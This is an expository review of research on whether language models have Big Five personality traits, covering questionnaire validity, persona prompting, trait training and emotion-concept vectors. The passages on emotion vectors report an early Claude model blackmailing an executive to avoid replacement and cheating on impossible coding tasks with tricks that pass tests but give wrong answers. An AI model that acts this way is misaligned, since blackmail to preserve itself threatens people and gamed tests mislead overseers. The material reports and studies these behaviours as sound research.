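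The model received one item at a time, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers recorded the most probable answer from the scale. Each respondent answered 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. Of the 419 items, 300 came from the IPIP-NEO (a public-domain Big Five questionnaire), 44 from the Big Five Inventory, and the rest from 11 scales on related subjects such as aggression and creativity.

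Some of the biographies describe personality directly, although Serapio-García and colleagues call them generic and many only list hobbies, jobs and family members. One person is "usually very shy", another seldom goes out because of depression and anxiety, and a third says people notice how organized they are. The tests were therefore partly measuring traits written in the prompt.

### Reliability and validity

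This table gives the results for nine of the models. Alpha measures internal consistency on the IPIP-NEO and is given as a range across its five scales. Agreement is the average correlation between the two Big Five questionnaires on the same trait. Margin is agreement minus the average correlation between different traits, ignoring the sign of those correlations. Serapio-García and colleagues required an agreement of at least .60 and a margin of at least .40.

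| Model | Post-trained? | Alpha | Agreement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | −.55 to .67 | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | yes | .75 to .93 | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | .84 to .96 | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | .95 to .98 | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 7B | no | .03 to .05 | −.01 | −.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | yes | .76 to .85 | .59 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | .29 to .53 | .28 | .09 |
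| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | .88 to .95 | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | yes | .95 to .97 | .90 | .48 |

The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters. Post-training makes the biggest difference. PaLM 62B and Flan-PaLM 62B are the same size, but only Flan-PaLM, which was trained to follow instructions, gives coherent answers. Size alone does not help, since even Llama 2 70B had alphas near or below zero without post-training. Among post-trained models, larger ones generally did better.

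Larger and post-trained models do better on these tests because they are better at the tasks involved. To answer as an animal-shelter worker, for example, a model has to follow the instruction, use the biography throughout and understand the item. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, noting that the results improved along with reading comprehension and reasoning. A base model's failure may therefore show only that it cannot take the test.

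The very high alphas are partly due to the length of the IPIP-NEO scales, which have 60 items each. At that length, alpha reaches .96 even when items correlate at only about .29 on average. The agreement of .90 between two separately written questionnaires is better evidence than the alphas.

The evidence that models distinguish the five traits is weaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on two questionnaires agree well, but its scores on different traits also correlate at .55 on average, so it separates the traits poorly. Even for Flan-PaLM 540B, the average is .39. This may be because models give likeable characters desirable scores on every trait.

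The 11 additional scales tested whether the Big Five scores relate to other characteristics as they do in people. Among Flan-PaLM 540B's respondents, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and at .73 with valuing conformity. In the larger post-trained models, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression, and more open ones considered themselves more creative. These results are sensible, but for each respondent, the same model answered every questionnaire with the same biography in the prompt.

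None of this shows that the answers form five factors. Serapio-García and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, but "with great caution", because 50 biographies repeated in 25 wordings do not vary randomly as people do. They also fixed the number of factors at five in advance. The best models reproduced much, but not all, of the human structure. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. GPT-4o's openness factor correlated at .90 with its openness scores, but its extraversion factor correlated at only .41 with its extraversion scores.

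### Changing a trait with adjectives

If a questionnaire measures a trait, changing the trait should change the score. To test this, Serapio-García and colleagues added trait adjectives to the biographies. They started with a list by Lewis Goldberg, whose adjectives also supplied most of the chimpanzee questionnaire, and expanded it to 104 adjectives. They then used qualifiers to turn each pair of opposites into nine levels. For extraversion, level 1 includes "extremely silent", level 4 "a bit silent", level 6 "a bit talkative" and level 9 "extremely talkative". Combining the five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies produced 2,250 prompts.

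In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the requested trait level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the whole five-point scale. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores also roughly followed the order of the requested levels, but its median rose only from 2.32 to 3.10. As one trait changed, scores on the other four stayed fairly steady, although conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat.

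Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores differed by an average of 3.67 points between the lowest and highest settings when the prompt set one trait, but by 2.53 when it set all five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference with all five was only 0.98.

These results show fine control over the scores, but the adjectives are similar in meaning to the items. A model that can connect "talkative" with "the life of the party" will score as intended, so the researchers also needed evidence from outside the questionnaires.

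### From questionnaire to social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues gave the same 2,250 descriptions to Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o, and asked the models to write Facebook status updates instead of giving ratings. They then scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a program developed to estimate personality from people's social media posts. For three of the models, they planned to collect 1.125 million updates each.

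The questionnaire scores correlated with the program's estimates at .67 on average. The requested trait levels also correlated with the estimates, with correlations ranging from .47 for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B to .89 for agreeableness in GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM 540B often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" when the prompt asked for extreme neuroticism, and words such as "happy" and "relaxing" when it asked for extreme emotional stability.

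This is the strongest result in the study, because the model had to use a list of adjectives to write posts, which is quite different from giving ratings. Serapio-García and colleagues compare the .67 with .38, the figure from earlier research on people, and conclude that questionnaires predict language models' writing better than people's. The comparison is unfair because the same adjectives preceded both the questionnaire and the request for posts, and the request told the model to make each post reflect the person's character. A closer human equivalent would be to give actors a character sheet and ask them to fill in a questionnaire and write a diary in that role.

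Flan-PaLM 540B expressed conservative political views when the researchers prompted it for very low openness. They attribute this to possible bias in the training data, but the adjectives in the prompt explain it, because they included "extremely socially conservative".

### Training a trait into a model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BIG5-CHAT* that prompts tend to produce superficial versions of traits, and that researchers often take the trait descriptions in these prompts from the same questionnaires they use to test the results. They also object that telling a model it is "the life of the party" makes little sense because a model cannot attend parties. They instead train models on text that reflects how people with different traits write.

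They started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' Big Five scores. From these they trained five "expert" versions of a small Llama model, one for each trait, to write like high or low scorers. They then used the experts to steer another model's replies. At each step, both networks give every possible next token a score *z*, and the software adds them:

z(combined) = z(base) + γ · z(expert),

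where a larger γ gives the expert more influence. Li and colleagues applied this to 10,000 everyday social situations and produced ten replies for each, one high and one low for every trait. The resulting 100,000 dialogues are only indirectly human, because models wrote them under the influence of what people had posted.

Li and colleagues used the dialogues to train two Llama 3 models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate replies that show the desired trait level. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make those replies more probable relative to replies that show the opposite level.

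Li and colleagues measured success mainly by how extreme the questionnaire scores became. On the Big Five Inventory, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 5.0 for "high" traits and 1.6 for "low" ones with a prompt alone. After fine-tuning, it averaged 5.0 and 1.3, so training added little except at the low end. They also report that the correlations between traits came closer to human ones, especially with supervised fine-tuning. This is a better sign of realism than extreme scores, since very few people would score a perfect 5.0.

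The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model gave less consistent results. After DPO, the versions trained for high and low neuroticism differed widely in neuroticism on the Big Five Inventory (3.5 and 1.1) but hardly at all on a 120-item IPIP-NEO (3.8 and 3.7).

Training also affected scores on reasoning tests. The large model averaged 60.9 after fine-tuning for high conscientiousness and 56.9 after fine-tuning for low conscientiousness, a difference in the direction human research would suggest. However, the original model, with no assigned trait, averaged 54.5, lower than both, so training changed more than the trait.

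### Continuous control

The Big Five traits vary by degree, and *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) presents a method for setting all five to any value from 0 to 100 instead of just high or low. A small network converts the five numbers into 64 vectors, which the software places before the conversation as if they were words. Training changes the small network but leaves the language model's own parameters fixed.

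The small network learns from two kinds of example. One consists of about 46,000 replies, some from BIG5-CHAT and some from Reddit users with known Big Five scores. The other consists of questionnaire answers that Cho and colleagues calculated by running the scoring key backwards. On a five-point scale with a target of *b*, the correct answer is

- 1 + 4b/100 for a forward-keyed item
- 5 − 4b/100 for a reverse-keyed item,

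rounded to a whole number. A target of 75 for extraversion therefore means answering 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to "tends to be quiet".

This made the conversations less natural, so Cho and colleagues added a second stage of training with DPO. Another model rated five candidate replies for naturalness and estimated the personality each one expressed. A reply's reward was its naturalness score minus the error in its personality profile, and training favoured the reply with the highest reward over the one with the lowest.

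To measure success, they had two copies of a model with different random profiles talk for ten turns, then asked judges which copy showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. They also gave the models two questionnaires that they had left out of training, and compared the scores with the targets. One of the rival methods, a steering vector, adds a trait-related pattern to the model's internal activity. Another, by Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PsychAdapter*, trains a separate module to make such additions. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with human judges for the conversations:

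| Method | Correct trait judgements | Naturalness (0–100) | Correlation of target and score | Average error (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait scores in the prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 | .93 | 20.7 |
| Steering vector | 78.5% | 20.2 | .45 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2% | 53.6 | .67 | 28.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | .99 | 10.5 |

FATE-5 has by far the best questionnaire results, but it is also the only method here trained on questionnaires. The new questionnaires covered the same traits with different items and wording, so its success is more than memorization. In conversation, it outperforms a simple prompt by about five percentage points, but the prompt produces more natural dialogue. No method could be expected to reach 100%, because some random pairs have nearly the same target.

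The other rows show that a model's traits can look different in questionnaires and in conversation. People recognized the steered model's traits about as often as those of FATE-5, yet its questionnaire error was 28.8, about what it would be if every trait were scored at the midpoint (28.9). Its unnatural writing may have spoiled its answers, but PsychAdapter had the same error even though its dialogue was much more natural. But when Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaire training from FATE-5, model judges' accuracy in recognizing its traits in conversation fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, so learning to answer the items evidently helped the model express the traits in conversation too.

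### Where the differences came from

There is strong evidence that large post-trained models can portray a Big Five profile consistently. They can answer different questionnaires coherently as the person they are portraying, adjust those answers by degrees, and express the same profile in other writing. This requires a good grasp of which human characteristics tend to occur together, as the sediment argument would predict.

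The high Cronbach's alphas and close agreement between tests that Serapio-García and colleagues found are much weaker evidence that a model has a personality profile of its own than that it understands personality. In a human study, respondents already differ in personality, but Serapio-García and colleagues created the differences through their prompts. A novelist who filled in two questionnaires on behalf of 50 characters would also get high alphas and close agreement between the tests. Her answers would show how well she understands personality, but not whether she is extraverted herself. If she rated every character half a point higher on extraversion, the correlations would stay the same, so these statistics cannot establish her own level of extraversion or a model's.

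Serapio-García's wording fits this reading. He says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, that models can reliably change how they "mimic personality" depending on the user.

To test for a model's own traits, researchers would have to treat each model as one respondent, assign it no persona, and compare many models on several occasions. Differences between models would have to be larger than those caused by rewording the test. Li and colleagues' baseline scores give a small indication of what the results might look like. With no assigned trait, the smaller Llama 3 model scored between 3.0 and 3.1 on all five scales of the Big Five Inventory, which could mean an average personality or a tendency to choose the middle answer. The larger one scored 4.4 for openness on that questionnaire but 3.6 on the IPIP-NEO.

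## Do the questions make sense for a system that answers only in text?

Most studies of personality in language models use items that psychologists wrote for people. A common objection, about content validity, is that many of these items do not apply to a language model. Zierahn and colleagues give the examples "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around", and cite three studies in which models frequently refused to answer items from personality tests. When a model does answer, it gives an ordinary number from 1 to 5, so readers cannot tell from the final score that an item did not apply.

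A questionnaire written for people may also miss characteristics that language models have and people lack, just as it may miss some that apes have. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) raises this doubt about giving a language model a ten-item Big Five test.

In the ape research, King tied each adjective to something a chimpanzee does, because some of the words might not otherwise apply. Whether the same can be done for language models depends on the item.

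### What the items presuppose

The 44-item Big Five Inventory is written for respondents with feelings, interests, beliefs and a social life. The last column of this table lists what some items could refer to in a language model. Nobody has validated these counterparts as measures.

| Item | What it presupposes | Possible counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Is depressed, blue | a lasting feeling | gloomy wording, or an internal pattern that represents sadness |
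| Gets nervous easily | a feeling and a readiness for it | hesitant or erratic replies under pressure |
| Has few artistic interests | an interest | which tasks it picks when offered a choice |
| Is generally trusting | a belief about other people | accepting users' claims without checking them |
| Is ingenious, a deep thinker | a belief about oneself | the quality of its solutions, which is an ability |
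| Is full of energy | a body | almost nothing, except perhaps long or lively replies |
| Is outgoing, sociable | seeking company | a chatty tone, but usually no choice of company |
| Is sometimes rude to others | a social act, often in words | rude replies |
| Perseveres until the task is finished | effort over time | continuing after a failed attempt |

Items about verbal behaviour transfer best, since a chatbot's reply can be rude in the same sense as a letter. Items about interests are harder to apply, because a person's interest in art shows in what she does in her free time, while a chatbot writes only when someone prompts it.

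Every item also assumes that respondents have a view of themselves, because each completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". People can answer by remembering how they have behaved, but a model taking a test usually has no record of its earlier conversations in the prompt, so it cannot check how often it was rude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's descriptions of itself need not have any connection to the model. The same model can play one character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it.

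### Rewriting the items

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a detailed attempt to repair the questionnaire in *LMLPA*, short for Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment. Their premise was that language models "lack emotions and actions", so a suitable test should only cover how they use language. They rewrote all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions beginning "To what extent do you...", drawing on research that links people's personalities to their choice of words. Here are some of the changes, with a few questions slightly shortened:

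| Trait | Original item | Rewritten question: "To what extent do you..." |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Does things efficiently | use your training dataset to answer questions efficiently? |
| Conscientiousness | Tends to be disorganized | tend to generate non-logical answers? |
| Extraversion | Generates a lot of enthusiasm | use exclamation points or express strong positive emotions? |
| Agreeableness | Has a forgiving nature | respond kindly even if the user is rude? |
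| Neuroticism | Is depressed, blue | generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy? |
| Neuroticism | Gets nervous easily | express low confidence or uncertainty when faced with emotional prompts? |

Five psychologists with 3.5 to 11 years of research experience reviewed the drafts in interviews of about an hour each. They largely accepted the questions on openness and extraversion but asked for more changes to the ones on conscientiousness and agreeableness. For example, one pointed out that "disorganized" describes how a person generally lives and works more than how they structure sentences. That comment led to the question about non-logical answers.

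All five found neuroticism difficult, because it concerns inner feelings and how stable they are. Three supported putting stressful situations into the questions, as in the last row of the table. However, these questions only mention a stressful situation without giving the model the emotional prompt itself, so its answer is a prediction about how it would respond.

To take the test, a model answers each question in one sentence that includes "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and gives a reason. An AI rater then scores the answer from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. Zheng and colleagues compared three AI raters with three human experts on 44 answers from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the AI raters. Its scores correlated with each expert's at .83 to .88, about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. It was rating its own answers, but the comparison with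 the experts gives some protection against favouritism.

### Reversing the options

Zheng and colleagues wanted open-ended questions partly because language models are sensitive to the order of multiple-choice options. To test for this, they reversed the options and used Cohen's weighted kappa to measure how well the results agreed with those from the original order. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version counts close answers as partial agreement. All three tests used GPT-4 Turbo.

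| Test | What the researchers reversed | Results that changed, out of 44 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inventory | the meaning of the numbers 1 to 5 | 16 | .401 |
| Rewritten questions | the order of the frequency words | 8 | .730 |
| Rewritten questions with AI rater | the meaning of the rater's numbers 1 to 5 | 6 | .877 |

One of the eight changes for the rewritten questions was only apparent. GPT-4 Turbo first answered that it "never" wrote disrespectful text and then that it "always" tried to be respectful. Zheng and colleagues recoded this pair by hand before calculating the .730 figure.

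The new format seems more reliable, but the tests are not equally hard. In the original inventory, reversing the scale changed a 5 from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", so a model that overlooked the change would reverse its score. In the new format, "never" keeps its meaning wherever it appears in the list. The 95% confidence intervals for .401 and .730 also overlap slightly, because there were only 44 items. The .877 measures whether the rater gives an answer the same score when the rater's scale is reversed, so it is weak evidence that the test-taker would give the same answer again.

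Zheng and colleagues also reported alphas between .869 and .936 for the five scales. These came from 250 prompts that combined 10 biographies with 25 personality descriptions, so they have the same weakness as the alphas Serapio-García and colleagues reported.

A principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, produced four components instead of five, with no separate component for conscientiousness. The conscientiousness questions about good work, such as checking facts and planning answers, mostly grouped with openness, while those about missing details, illogical answers and losing focus grouped with neuroticism. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some traits look alike when language is the only evidence.

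### What the new questions measure

The component may also be missing because many of the rewritten questions measure competence. Three of the eight neuroticism questions ask whether the model stays coherent on complex tasks, becomes confused by difficult prompts, or makes up information. The conscientiousness questions about illogical answers and lost focus are very similar. A weak model that answered them all accurately would seem careless and neurotic, even if it only lacked ability.

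The neuroticism scale also contradicts itself. It treats both expressing uncertainty and inventing an answer to a question outside the training data as neurotic. A model that admits it doesn't know something therefore scores higher on one question and lower on the other. Frequent uncertainty may be a sign of anxiety in a person, but in a language model it can accurately reflect what the model doesn't know.

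When Zheng and colleagues prompted three models to show different levels of each trait, the scores generally rose with the requested level but stayed short of the extremes. However, Llama 3 8B's neuroticism score fell to around 2 when the prompt asked for the highest level. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards caused the drop. This scale may also have contributed, because a model can play a nervous person in coherent sentences, and it would count that coherence as emotional stability.

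The more basic problem is that the model still describes itself. For the question about exclamation points, it only estimates how often it uses them and does not have to write anything enthusiastic. It has no better access to its habits than it did with the original items, and it may have even less access to how it uses its "training dataset". The new wording also does not stop it from answering like a person. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the item about its range on artistic topics to avoid assuming human interests, but GPT-4 Turbo still explained its answer by claiming a feeling: "I feel more comfortable sticking to what I know".

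Language is a reasonable place to look for personality. Zheng and colleagues summarise research which found that people high in neuroticism use more negative emotion words and refer to themselves more often in the first person, while extraverts use more positive emotion words and more confident, informal language. A better fix would therefore be to collect a model's writing on many tasks and count these features.

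Even then, researchers would need to show that the features mean the same thing in models as in people. For people, researchers could compare word use with other evidence of the same trait, such as questionnaires. A commercial model's cheerfulness may reflect only its developer's choices, much as a shop assistant's greeting may follow company policy.

Rewriting the questions solves part of the problem. In *Personality Without Persons?* (July 2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories for language models. Items adapted for models could reach a sufficient level, while the original human items did not. This is good evidence against giving models an unaltered human questionnaire. But suitable items are only a minimum requirement. When the researchers gave the best inventory to 244 models, it captured hardly any meaningful differences between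 them.

### Models that act

Language models can now take actions. Developers connect them to file systems, email accounts and web browsers, so a model can run a program or send a message by writing text in the right format. Such systems are often called agents.

Many items that made little sense for a chatbot now make sense for an agent, especially the conscientiousness items, because they are mostly about acting. An agent can persevere, make plans and follow through with them, do a thorough job or be easily distracted. Even "I leave my belongings around" roughly describes a coding agent that leaves temporary files all over a project.

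Even when an item refers to something a model does, its meaning can be unclear. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a program that added up lists of numbers impossibly fast. In some attempts, the model tried several methods and then reported that the time limit was probably too strict. In 30% of attempts, it kept going until it found a trick that passed the tests but would give wrong answers on other lists. The attempts that cheated might well score higher on "perseveres until the task is finished" than those that reported the problem.

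In another of their examples, a model counting words gave a "FINAL answer", then an "ABSOLUTELY FINAL ANSWER", and then looked once more. This could count as thoroughness or anxiety. The word "lazy" caused a similar problem in the ape studies.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

It is harder to judge whether models lack emotions. Questionnaire answers are poor evidence, even when they change in a sensible way. Prompts designed to provoke anxiety raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxing prompts partly reverse the effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model could produce this result just by using associations it learned during training between different aspects of anxiety.

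Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked instead at the numbers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes as it processes text. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and calculated a vector for each emotion:

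v(emotion) = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all emotions.

They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting list of numbers represents what is distinctive about the model's activity when it processes an emotion such as fear.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one set of prompts, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the dose varied. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. The main dimension along which the vectors differ correlated at .81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the next at .66 with ratings of their intensity.

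*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of .83 and .76 for pleasantness in two smaller models with publicly available parameters. The match for intensity seems less robust. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in two such models, it depended more than the match for pleasantness on which stories researchers used. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by the arrangement, since even a simple analysis of the emotion words might produce it.

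Steering the model with these vectors provides stronger evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On average, adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

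Steering also affected more serious behaviour. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of attempts. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and steering with "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly increased.

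Adding an artificial pattern can also disrupt a model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model between joy and anger. Three raters who were not told the steering direction all recognised the intended tone, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. The blackmail and cheating results are more informative because the model in those experiments could still reason and carry out a plan.

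In some of the programming attempts, the "desperate" vector increased cheating without any visible emotion in the text. This is a serious problem for Zheng and colleagues' approach, because a question about how often a model writes sad or hopeless text would not detect an internal pattern that changes the model's behavior while its writing stays calm.

### From a representation to a feeling

These experiments show that at least one model represents emotions and that these representations influence its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions" and say they are not claiming that the model feels anything. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, likewise separates a state's effects from what, if anything, it feels like to have it. Steering can show that a pattern causes blackmail, but the result would be the same whether or not the model felt desperate.

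Some psychologists question even the term "functional emotions". In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions both help to interpret a situation and reorganise how the mind deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude evaluates emotional situations to some extent, but see no such reorganisation. They also note that the same human emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

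The argument about consistency is weaker than it looks, because each vector is an average over many stories, and an average gives a single direction however much the individual stories vary. The missing reorganisation is a better objection, but Goldenberg and Gross overstate it. The network does perform a fixed sequence of calculations for each token, as they say, but a model may write thousands of tokens before it acts, and steering can change how that longer process unfolds. When Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed "calm", Claude interrupted itself, wrote in capitals and openly considered cheating. They did not report a test of whether its attention also narrowed. Goldenberg and Gross say that emotion does not require a biological body, and that they would accept sustained changes in attention, speed and behaviour as evidence of it.

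For a personality test, how long an emotion lasts matters as much as whether it occurs. Neuroticism is a lasting tendency, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the example of Claude writing a story, where the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent mood and found no convincing sign of one, although their methods could have missed it.

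However, a lasting tendency does not require a constant mood, since someone who gets nervous easily is not nervous all the time. The closest thing to a lasting tendency in the study came from post-training, which made patterns such as "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active just before Claude replied, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. These changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of .90.

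This would be a more promising basis for measuring something like neuroticism than asking a model whether it is depressed. Researchers could record how readily the "nervous" pattern becomes active in many situations and whether it affects what the model does. They would also have to compare many models, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues examined only one.

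## Do a model's answers reflect traits or habits of answering?

Even if every item on a questionnaire applies to a language model, the model's answers may depend on something other than the items' content. The same is true of people. Some tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a bias called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in human surveys. Others choose answers that make them look good. Psychologists have methods for detecting both habits, and researchers have applied these methods to language models since 2023.

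### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. After flipping the answers to the reverse-keyed items, they calculated each respondent's "agree bias", which is the average for the forward-keyed items minus the average for the reverse-keyed ones. Someone who answers according to content gets about 0, while a program that always answers 5 gets 5 − 1 = 4.

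GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often agreed both with an item about being extraverted and with its opposite. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of 1.5, compared with a human average close to zero. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is high but within the normal range. A bias of 1.5 would be very unusual in a person.

A habit of giving the same answer to nearly every item can produce an ordinary personality profile. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested older models that had no post-training on about 1,000 items, with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very accurate" for 98.89% of them, but its five trait scores still fell between 2.89 and 3.60, much like the human averages of 2.80 to 3.66.

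The scoring key explains this. If about 60% of the openness items are forward-keyed, answering "very accurate" to all of them gives .6 × 5 + .4 × 1 = 3.4, and the model's openness score was 3.38. When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the score became 2.62, close to the 2.6 expected if the model kept picking the first option, now "very inaccurate". Its openness score therefore measured only the share of forward-keyed items. The only warning sign was that its scored answers varied more than people's, with a standard deviation of 1.97 compared with 1.13, because nearly every answer counted as a 5 or a 1.

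Song and colleagues proposed option-order symmetry as a minimum requirement, meaning that a respondent's answer should stay the same when the order of the options changes. Their models failed, which is not surprising because the models had no post-training. But Zheng and colleagues reversed the scale of the Big Five Inventory and found that GPT-4 Turbo did not fully meet the requirement either.

### Looking for the five factors

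If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, its items should group the same way in both. Sühr and colleagues tested this with the BFI-2 on three models. To get enough variation, they had each model answer as 100 characters, such as a vegan in marketing who does yoga every day. In human data, the 12 items of each dimension load on their own component, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends. None of the models produced this pattern, whether or not the prompt included earlier questions and answers. Only GPT-4 partly separated the forward-keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones.

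They also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor and checks how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which psychologists usually want to be at least .95. With five factors and all the items, GPT-4 reached .58 at best, GPT-3.5 .36 and Llama 2 .32.

The fit for people's answers was only .71 on the 50-item questionnaire, so a simple five-factor model does not fit them well either. Their fit becomes acceptable, or very nearly so, when the model also includes the facets and a factor for acquiescence. The software could not find a solution for that version with the language models' answers. Llama 2 had an average alpha of .94 in one condition, even though the fit for its individual traits averaged only .49. Sühr and colleagues point out that alpha provides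 little information about how reliably a scale measures a trait if the items do not reflect that trait.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, did not give the models characters to play. They used two questionnaires, a 60-item HEXACO test and a measure of unpleasant traits such as "Sadistic Cruelty". They collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models, varying the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. They compared these answers with those of 365 people.

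Human answers to the HEXACO test formed seven factors, most of which made sense. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from unrelated traits. Because these items had only their reverse keying in common, the factor reflected how the models answered rather than the items' content. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

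Across GPT-3.5's 399 sets of answers, Sadistic Cruelty correlated at +.40 with Honesty-Humility, while in people the correlation was −.33. It is hard to imagine a trait that makes someone both more sadistic and more honest, so the model's average scores alone could mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on Sadistic Cruelty and Entitlement Rage, which would be alarming in a widely used chatbot if the scores reflected traits.

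Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this study. They treated each model as a population, but 400 sets of answers from one model may be more like one person taking the same test 400 times, and we would not expect five or six factors from that. The study shows that these repeated answers do not behave like a human sample, but not that models lack traits.

### Looking good

Acquiescence raises the answer to every item, whereas people who want to make a good impression agree that they are hard-working but deny that they are moody. Psychologists call this second habit socially desirable responding. It usually raises scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lowers them on neuroticism.

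Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this pattern in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They presented Big Five items in batches of different sizes and started a new chat for each batch. With one item per batch, GPT-4's neuroticism score was 2.87. With 20, the score fell to 2.02, and GPT-4's scores on the other four traits rose by about 0.75 points, or 1.22 human standard deviations.

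A trait should not depend on how many questions are asked at once. If a model gives more flattering answers when it sees 20 items together, one explanation is that the items together make it obvious that the text is a personality test. Another is that a few flattering answers early in a batch make more of them likely later.

The researchers said in an interview with Stanford HAI, *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked*, that neither shuffling nor paraphrasing the questions removed the bias towards desirable answers. If the models had only memorised the desirable answers to well-known items, they should have shown less bias on the paraphrases. Reversing the items so that high numbers became undesirable reduced the bias slightly. Question order can still affect individual scores, since *LLMs and Personalities*, by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, found large variability when the Big Five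 Inventory was shuffled.

The desirable profile has mostly persisted in newer models. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives these averages on the Big Five Inventory, from 20 runs per model:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
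| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

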